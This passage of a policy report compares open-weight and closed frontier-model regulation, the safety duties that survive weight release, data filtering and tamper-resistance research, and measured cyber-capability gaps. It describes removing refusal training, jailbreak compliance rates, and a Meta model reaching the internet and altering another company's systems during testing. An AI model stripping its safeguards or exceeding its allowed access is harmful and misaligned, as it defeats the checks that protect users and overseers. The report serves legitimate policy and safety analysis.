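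The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the laws in California and New York and a similar Illinois bill, which was then awaiting signature. The draft differs in adding a revenue test to the basic category of frontier developer. In California, a small company that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report and disclose incidents. Under the draft, a company below the revenue line could fall outside the scheme entirely. That would be a large gap, particularly for open-weight models, because a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how widely others use weights it has given away. The Californian test is uneven for the same reason.

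The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require covered developers to publish a safety framework, report on their testing and notify regulators of serious incidents. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, licensed auditors called Independent Verification Organizations would check whether companies followed their frameworks and whether their safeguards were adequate. Neither California's nor New York's law requires such an audit. An auditor could examine an open-weight developer's tests as easily as a closed developer's if the audit came before release.

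The draft would also override (preempt) for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as bringing SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill up to the federal level, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. The draft would also override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The sponsors note that AB 2013 has no size threshold and mention its effect on open-source developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks the preemption is so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

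Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of the draft as the Frontier Act. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Coverage therefore depends on whether a company is a large frontier developer, and publishing a model's weights would not by itself change that status.

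Two Senate bills would create stronger federal bodies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations from deploying a model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The bill treats any release outside the developer's custody as deployment, which clearly includes publishing weights. In September 2026 Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reported.

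These bills are unlikely to pass in their present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and could change the definitions, including the compute threshold that Anthropic and David Sacks already dispute.

| Scheme | Measure | Line | Treatment of open weights | Legal force |
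|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Training compute and range of abilities | About 10²³ FLOP, under the guidelines | Less documentation if the licence is open-source and the model is free | Binding |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capability, presumed from compute, or designation | Level of the most advanced models; presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | Same duties as closed models | Binding; fines since August 2026 |
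| EU Code, security duties | Comparison with downloadable models | Best open-weight model | Duties end on publication; weaker closed models are exempt | Voluntary way to show compliance |
| California SB 53 | Compute, plus revenue for the fuller duties | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million | No exemption | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Compute and revenue | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million | No exemption | Binding from January 2027 |
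| Executive Order 14110 | Danger at specific tasks, with compute as a temporary test | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological data | Covered, with a separate study of open weights | Revoked January 2025 |
| NTIA report, 2024 | Marginal risk | None set | No restrictions for now, but continued monitoring | Advice only |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Compute and comparison with open models | 10²⁶ operations, or the best open-weight model if higher | Published weights exempt | Dropped May 2025, before compliance began |
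| Great American AI Act | Class of model and developer's revenue | Federal version of the state tests, with a wider revenue test | Would replace state laws that cover both kinds of model | Discussion draft |
| Frontier Act | Class of developer | Large frontier developers | Publishing weights would not change a developer's class | Introduced in the House |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Compute | 10²⁶ operations | Publication would count as deployment | Introduced in the Senate |

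## Which safety duties survive the release of weights

European and Californian law places its main safety duties on open-weight and closed developers alike. Nine duties recur in laws, codes and company policies: assessing risk, testing before release, documenting the model, securing its weights, monitoring use, banning abusive users, repairing faults, reporting incidents and withdrawing a dangerous model. An open-weight developer can no longer carry out some of these once the weights are public.

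### The nine duties, one by one

Any developer can assess risks, run tests and write documentation while it holds the only copy of a model. Open weights make assessment and testing harder because the developer has to consider how other people will modify the model. Tse and colleagues add that a developer should retest when the mode of release changes. A company that tested a model as a hosted service and later decides to publish the weights would have to test it again, assuming nobody is running its filters. Documentation may be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since researchers can check the developer's claims against the weights and downstream developers learn which weaknesses they are taking on.

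The duty to guard the weights against theft ends on publication, as it does under the EU Code and SB 53.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer monitor its use, ban users, repair existing copies or withdraw the model, though these duties matter mostly after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned everyone to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month. A developer can post a corrected version of an open-weight model but, as the *International AI Safety Report*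 (2025) points out, cannot ensure that existing copies get the update.

Incident reporting is only partly possible after the release of weights. A developer can report what went wrong during its own training and testing, but it depends on other people to tell it about incidents after release. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed models, checks on altered copies that people post publicly, and warnings shared between companies.

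| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Can assess before release and update from usage data | Can do the same, but must consider altered versions and sees little of how people use them | Met equally |
| Testing before release | Tests the model it will run | Must also test versions without safeguards | Met equally |
| Documentation | Describes the model and its tests | Does the same, and outsiders can check more of it | Met equally |
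| Reporting incidents | Finds many in its own logs | Can report incidents in development and any it hears of later | Met equally for known incidents |
| Securing the weights | Continues for as long as the model stays closed | Ends on publication | Met only before release |
| Monitoring use | Logs requests | Can log requests only to its own hosted service | Impossible for downloaded copies |
| Banning users | Closes accounts | Can close accounts only on its own service | Impossible for downloaded copies |
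| Repairing faults | Replaces the model for everyone | Can offer a corrected version that users may ignore | Impossible for downloaded copies |
| Withdrawing the model | Switches it off | Can stop offering downloads | Impossible for downloaded copies |

A developer that first runs its model as a hosted service can carry out the duties in the last four rows until it releases the weights. During that stage it can monitor use, ban users, repair the model and withdraw it.

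Closed developers also perform these duties imperfectly. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the guardrails of hosted models, and that providers see little of what happens to their models' answers. But a provider that discovers a problem can still act on every copy of its model.

### Safeguards around a model and safeguards trained into it

A closed model usually has several layers of software around it. One program may check each request for signs of harmful intent, another may check the answer, and a third may look through an account's history for patterns of abuse. These external safeguards run on the developer's machines and are not part of the weights. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published filters for use with their open-weight models, but anyone who runs a model can leave the filter out.

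Such filters do little against a determined attacker, but they are still worth publishing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says they help against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and that downstream developers can build them into their products.

Safeguards trained into a model's weights are included in every copy. The most common is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This mostly teaches the model when to withhold dangerous information, which stays in the weights, so someone who has the weights can often undo the training quickly and cheaply. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Downstream developers can also weaken refusals by accident while adapting a model for ordinary work.

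According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models that would be harder to find through a monitored service.

Because refusals are fragile, researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, to make weights harder to alter, and to measure before release how dangerous an altered model would be.

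### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous information from training data keeps a model from revealing it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some learned from the full collection, while for others the researchers first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

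Their filter had two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words and let the rest through. This cleared more than 91% of the documents with little computation. A small classifier, a model trained to sort text, could then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every flagged document without using the classifier.

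To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used questions about dual-use biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They had to clean up the test first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of four answers. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

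The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, using about 300 million tokens. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights after a batch of examples.) That was more than ten times the resistance of the best defences added after training.

This attack is still small in absolute terms. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be assembling a good collection of dangerous texts, which takes expertise. Producing the harmless stand-in data and its tests cost more than $200,000. Nobody has yet measured how much the need for such texts would slow a serious group.

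A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone supplies to it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding a defence that scrambles how the model processes harmful material made this less of a problem. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper may need the model less, though a model that explains a difficult paper to a novice could still help considerably.

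OpenAI got a less encouraging result from gpt-oss. It roughly halved the biology-related text in the model's training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been filtered this way. The two findings are compatible because halving the text on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything their filter could catch. A rule that only required developers to filter their data would treat both approaches as compliant.

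A follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This suppressed the unwanted ability with less damage to the model's other abilities, worked better on larger models, and held up against adversarial fine-tuning. According to the paper, the improvement with size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and filtering should not be the only safeguard.

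Developers increasingly train on text written by other models, which can also introduce dangerous material into the training data. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes weights, used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its model Inkling. A developer that does this would need to filter the generated text as carefully as it filters web pages.

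Filtering works much better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* plausibly attributes this to the fact that much biological knowledge consists of specific protocols and results, which a model learns from specific documents. Finding a software flaw depends more on general skill at reading and writing code, which developers want their models to have. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the abilities that may be too intertwined for filtering to separate. This complicates the American debate because the benchmark in the June executive order measures only hacking.

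### Making the weights resist tampering

Developers can also try to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover after a model has learned it. Some methods train the model against simulated attacks so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Others, known as unlearning, are meant to erase knowledge of a subject from a finished model.

How well a defence appears to resist fine-tuning depends heavily on who tests it. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so commercial developers are unlikely to adopt them.

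Some methods also fail without an attacker. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless text soon eroded the defences added after training, while models trained on filtered data did not regain the removed knowledge. A hospital adapting a model to its own records could therefore remove a safeguard without noticing.

*TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to how researchers measure resistance to tampering. Papers differ in the attacks they try, the attacker they assume and the scores they report, so readers can't easily compare two defences. Its toolkit tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering under the same conditions. This is a good start, but Casper and colleagues want tests to cover a much wider range, including compressing a model, merging it with another and distilling it. A defence that holds against fine-tuning may fail against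 one of these.

Legally requiring open weights to be "tamper-resistant" would be a poor idea until there is a trusted test for it. No current model would comply under a strict reading, and almost any model might if officials accepted the developer's own test. It would be more useful to require developers to let independent teams attack the model and to report what those teams found, because developers can do this today and the results would reveal a weak defence.

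### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards can still test how dangerous its model is without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss by making a test version as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had good data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

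OpenAI first removed the model's refusals, with little effect on its abilities. It then trained one version to be better at biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 exercises from hacking contests. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning methods throughout, so the tests assumed an attacker with some of the best tools in the industry.

The comparison with other models went as follows:

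- **Biology, OpenAI's own tests.** The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every test except one, where it was a single point ahead. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by little.
- **Biology, outside tests.** On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.
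- **Hacking.** The extra training made almost no difference, and every version scored the same as o3 or lower. In simulated networks, none of the models, including o3, succeeded without hints.

OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either. OpenAI then published the weights.

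The study asks the right question for an open-weight release, but its answer is very uncertain. The training data was fairly small and the tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might make the model more dangerous. Someone could also train it further on the biology texts that OpenAI had left out. On the other hand, the researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because they didn't give rival open-weight models the same dangerous training. They also warn that small increases in capability across successive releases could add up to a dangerous level.

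The effect of repeated attempts is hard to capture in a score. Wallace and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that solving 75% of the professional-level contest problems would take 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker trying to break into a live system, but would matter much less to someone searching published code for flaws on a private machine.

Thinking Machines ran a similar exercise in 2026 for Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, whose weights it held back until testing was finished. Before release, four outside organisations examined Inkling for different dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and attempts to escape control. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, and found that they offered no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models gave. This test was narrower than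 OpenAI's, which also trained the model to get better at the dangerous tasks. It also judged the models only against existing open-weight models, so if those were already dangerous, Inkling could be equally dangerous and still pass.

### What Casper and colleagues leave open

Few developers report doing anything comparable. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation, for information on safeguards suited to open weights.

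| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Tests of deliberately altered versions | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Release in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and altered versions | 0 |

A developer may have used a safeguard without writing about it, and staged release has since become less rare, as GLM-5.3 and Inkling-Small show. The second row, on testing altered versions, is still hard to excuse, because such testing requires only time, computing power and staff who know how to fine-tune a model. The row is also consistent with the review by Paskov and colleagues, who found that most of the model families they examined met none of their standards for testing.

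Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved problems, several of which concern duties that the developer loses at release. For monitoring, researchers have tried to hide a mark in the weights so that anyone who finds a suspicious model can tell where it came from, but current marks often disappear after ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning. Other researchers compare models to work out which were derived from others, but doing this for everything on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Even a perfect method would identify only models that investigators can obtain, so it would miss copies in private use.

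Some forms of partial release could preserve bans and withdrawal. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, or lock the model to approved hardware. However, an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and nobody knows how the difficulty changes with model size. Encryption that lets users run a model without being able to read its weights works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Casper and colleagues treat these methods as possible steps toward publication, because a person who depends on the developer's server or permission doesn't have an open-weight model in the usual sense.

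### One test, with different duties above the line

These findings support applying the same capability test to open-weight and closed models, then giving their developers different duties. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for the common test with an example from Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy says it makes no sense for this plan to exempt 1.2 from the testing that 1.1 would need.

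People who argue for different duties reject a simple choice between open and closed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that a developer's freedom to publish should depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Tse and colleagues propose a similar scheme with three zones. A developer could publish a green-zone model with ordinary documentation, would release a yellow-zone model in stages or to selected users, and would suspend the release of a red-zone model.

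Tse and colleagues would also set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models. Most of the apparent conflict with a common test for open-weight and closed models disappears if testers examine both with good tools and without refusals or filters. The score then measures what the model can do, and the regulator considers safeguards separately when deciding which duties are enough. An open-weight model would still need some margin for improvements outsiders make later.

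Above the line, each developer would pursue the same aims by whatever means it has:

| Aim | Duties for a closed model | Duties for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Know the worst it could do | Test before release and after each upgrade | Test deliberately altered versions before publication, with outside auditors |
| Prevent misuse | Filter requests, check customers and ban abusers | Show that the altered model lacks the dangerous ability or adds little to what is available |
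| Learn from real use | Monitor accounts | Run a monitored service first, then keep a public channel for reports |
| Deal with faults | Repair or withdraw the model | Repair before publication; afterwards offer corrected versions and warn users |
| Prevent theft | Guard the weights throughout | Guard the weights until publication |

Outside auditors would need the weights themselves, because they can't assess an altered version of a model by querying the hosted one. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute count full-access audits, along with filtering training data, among the most important techniques for open-weight models. Auditors could also help small developers that lack OpenAI's equipment for testing how dangerous a model can be made.

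A monitored stage provides limited evidence about misuse, because people who plan to misuse a model have every reason to wait for the weights. It can still give defenders an early chance to find and patch flaws, and show how ordinary users behave. Thinking Machines, which favours this approach, admits that it has not decided what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. It also sells a hosted fine-tuning service, one of the intermediate stages it recommends.

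### Whether stricter duties amount to a ban

Supporters of open models have long suspected that safety rules would be used against them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has quoted an advocate who thought large companies were lobbying for licences on big models partly to avoid competing with open source.

The duties proposed here give that suspicion some basis. A closed developer whose model does badly in a test can add filters, restrict who may use it and then release it. An open-weight developer taking the same test has no such remedy. If the altered model has a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to remove, the developer must either abandon its plan to release the weights or publish a dangerous model. Months of testing would also hurt a small company far more than a large one.

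MacCarthy replies that a review is different from a ban. He thinks a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from the duties others have. He does want the government to ban individual models that fail review. Some object that testing is pointless when people can strip out a model's safeguards. MacCarthy answers that closed models can lose theirs too, through fine-tuning or distillation. That answer is weak, because a closed provider can watch for this and respond. A better answer is that worst-case testing is done as if the safeguards were already gone, so the results remain informative after someone removes them.

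Experience so far also suggests that testing does not prevent publication. OpenAI tested an altered version of gpt-oss before publishing the model, and Thinking Machines did the same with Inkling. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, less than the 30 days that the American review allows for a closed model. A developer whose model falls below the line would have no duty beyond the test itself, and a few cheap benchmark runs should be enough to show that a model falls far below it.

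However, gpt-oss and Inkling passed because they were not especially dangerous by the standards of their time. Their releases show that the duties need not stop an ordinary release, but give no guidance on a model that is clearly over the danger threshold. If the danger is biological, the developer might filter the training data and retrain the model, at great expense. No known method removes a model's hacking ability while keeping it good at programming. A rule that required proof of safety would therefore keep the weights of the best hacking models private indefinitely, and critics would be right to call it a ban on those releases. A rule that required outside testing and a period of early access for defenders would only delay publication, and any risk left at the end of that period would remain. Legislators have to choose between these rules based on how much a published model adds to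 what attackers already have.

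## Misuse: the capability gap and the added risk of open weights

How much an open-weight model adds to what attackers already have depends largely on when it is released. Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed models at hacking. The capability gap is the length of this delay, during which defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws.

### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI looked for the closed model that each open-weight model matched and counted the months between their releases.

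AISI used 70 narrow tasks to test separate skills, such as reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

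AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated network built for attack practice (a cyber range). It has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to full compromise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

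AISI used these results to estimate a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the cyber range as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer ranges to compare. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, though extra runs help little if the model always stalls at the same step. AISI calculated these costs from the developers'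 advertised prices but did not run the open-weight models on the developers' own services, so real costs may differ.

The study probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because AISI made no special effort to maximize their performance. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results cover only hacking, and AISI says they support no inference about other abilities.

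AISI also warned that the result does not predict when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps. If the new abilities were harder to copy, the gap could have widened again.

### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

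Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. The closed models' 76% in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

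| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran its own code on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. Its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The institutes call the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a small set of tests. They also switched off the filters around the American models, which ordinary users can't do.

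K3's weakness at hacking was surprising because it did well on general tests. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, as Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about exploits. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, filters on a closed model slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as stopping individual misusers, though in this case the barrier did not last long.

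Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. The company reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although the two organisations ran the test differently. Researchers at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On this one skill, the jump seen in Mythos Preview reached open weights less than five months after Anthropic announced that model on 7 April.

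A broader measure gives a longer delay. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of several hacking benchmarks and places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 may be better at writing exploits than at hacking in general, which could explain the difference.

The most recent measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. By then, AISI had built harder ranges with stronger security. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results. On a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a version the models had to break into from outside, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did, though their average performance was similar.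 A successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. With so few runs, either model could still be modestly better.

Neither model could break into Zero Energy, a well-secured network in which AISI had planted no route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models, OpenAI's newest, both succeeded in every completed run with their hacking safeguards switched off. The gap has therefore stayed about the same length, while open-weight models have gained much more dangerous abilities.

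K3.1 Pro also shows how much a published model can improve. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is Kimi K3 with much more training after the main run. An assessment of K3 as released gave little indication of what the same base model could do three months later.

### CAISI's record on Chinese models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and CAISI has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. It scores models on a common scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points ahead should solve about 91% of them.

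In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 at hacking. In April 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to a closed model six months older in general ability and to one four months older in hacking. AISI also arrived at a four-month gap, and the agreement makes that figure more credible because CAISI used different benchmarks.

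A single figure for the capability gap can be misleading because models learn some skills before others. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1% on a private test of moving software between programming languages, but they scored nearly the same on high-school competition maths.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Several | Hacking | 6–10 months |
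| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Several hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
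| Faisal, on AISI's test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Harder simulated networks | About 4.5 months |

CAISI also tests how readily models help with harmful requests. In 2025, DeepSeek models answered 94% of malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose.

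### Thin evidence on biology

No public study comparable to AISI's has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. But that test measures whether a model complies. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gives wrong instructions would get the same score as one that could help.

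OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss comes closest to measuring the capability gap. The altered model roughly matched o3, which had come out less than four months earlier, but this is only one pair of models from one company.

Older experiments on misuse disagree, partly because of their design. In 2023, researchers gave hackathon participants a version of Meta's Llama 2 modified not to refuse requests, and some obtained nearly all the information needed to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. The study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure how much the model had helped. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, included such a group and found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with and without a language model. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so neither is a good guide to the current risk.

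The lack of evidence matters for the American review because its benchmark covers only hacking, so nobody can safely apply the four-to-seven-month figure to pathogens. The gap might be shorter in biology, since any developer can train on the published papers that contain much of the relevant knowledge, or longer if the best closed developers have specialist data that others lack.

### How much time a 30-day review gives defenders

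Suppose a closed model turns out to be exceptionally good at hacking, and its developer gives it to the government for the full 30 days. Using AISI's estimate of the gap, the abilities would then spread as follows:

| Stage | Length | Who can use the abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Government review | Up to 1 month | The developer and the government |
| Early access | Not specified in the order | Also the trusted partners |
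| Public release of the closed model | 4–7 months | Also customers, behind the developer's filters |
| Release of an equal open-weight model | No end | Anyone, without filters |

If there is no early-access period, the total time before the open-weight release is five to eight months, and the review takes up between an eighth and a fifth of it.

Even that assumes the review delays the open-weight model too. It might if open-weight developers catch up by training on the closed model's answers, because they can't start until the closed model is public. If they catch up through their own research, a review of the closed model won't slow them down. The open-weight model will then arrive four to seven months after the closed model was ready, and defenders who are not trusted partners will have three to six months with the closed model instead of four to seven.

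Defenders can still do a lot in this time. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Organisations can also tighten their ordinary security, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises. The Zero Energy result supports this advice, since even the best open-weight model failed to get into a well-secured network. This protection may be temporary, because AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

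Finding a flaw helps only if the fix reaches users before attackers learn about the flaw. Mozilla publishes the code for a fix to its Firefox browser before it ships the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. Working only from public information, GLM-5.3 used the fixes to work out the flaws and attack the version people were still running. It succeeded against all six September and October Firefox releases in the test, building web pages that could steal a file from anyone who visited. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours.

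The experiment doesn't show that any criminal can now do this for $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

The defenders' head start does carry a risk, because attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw. Mozilla now updates Firefox weekly, so users wait about six days for a fix published the day after an update. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit would have about four days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would take Mozilla little effort compared with the months of work needed to find the flaws.

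A review that covers only the closed model is therefore useful but limited. It gives the government early notice of abilities that will probably reach everyone within months, and it lets partners start patching. But it reveals little about the open-weight model that arrives later, which may have different strengths. K3 did well on general tests, but it would have been incorrect to assume in July that it would match the closed models in hacking.

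The joint evaluation of K3 also shows that testers don't always need a review scheme to examine an open-weight model before its weights are public. AISI and CAISI were able to publish their findings four days before the planned release of the weights because Moonshot had offered a hosted version first. Four days is far too short for defenders to do much, though, and outsiders would have no time if a developer released the weights on the same day as the hosted version.

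### The marginal-risk argument

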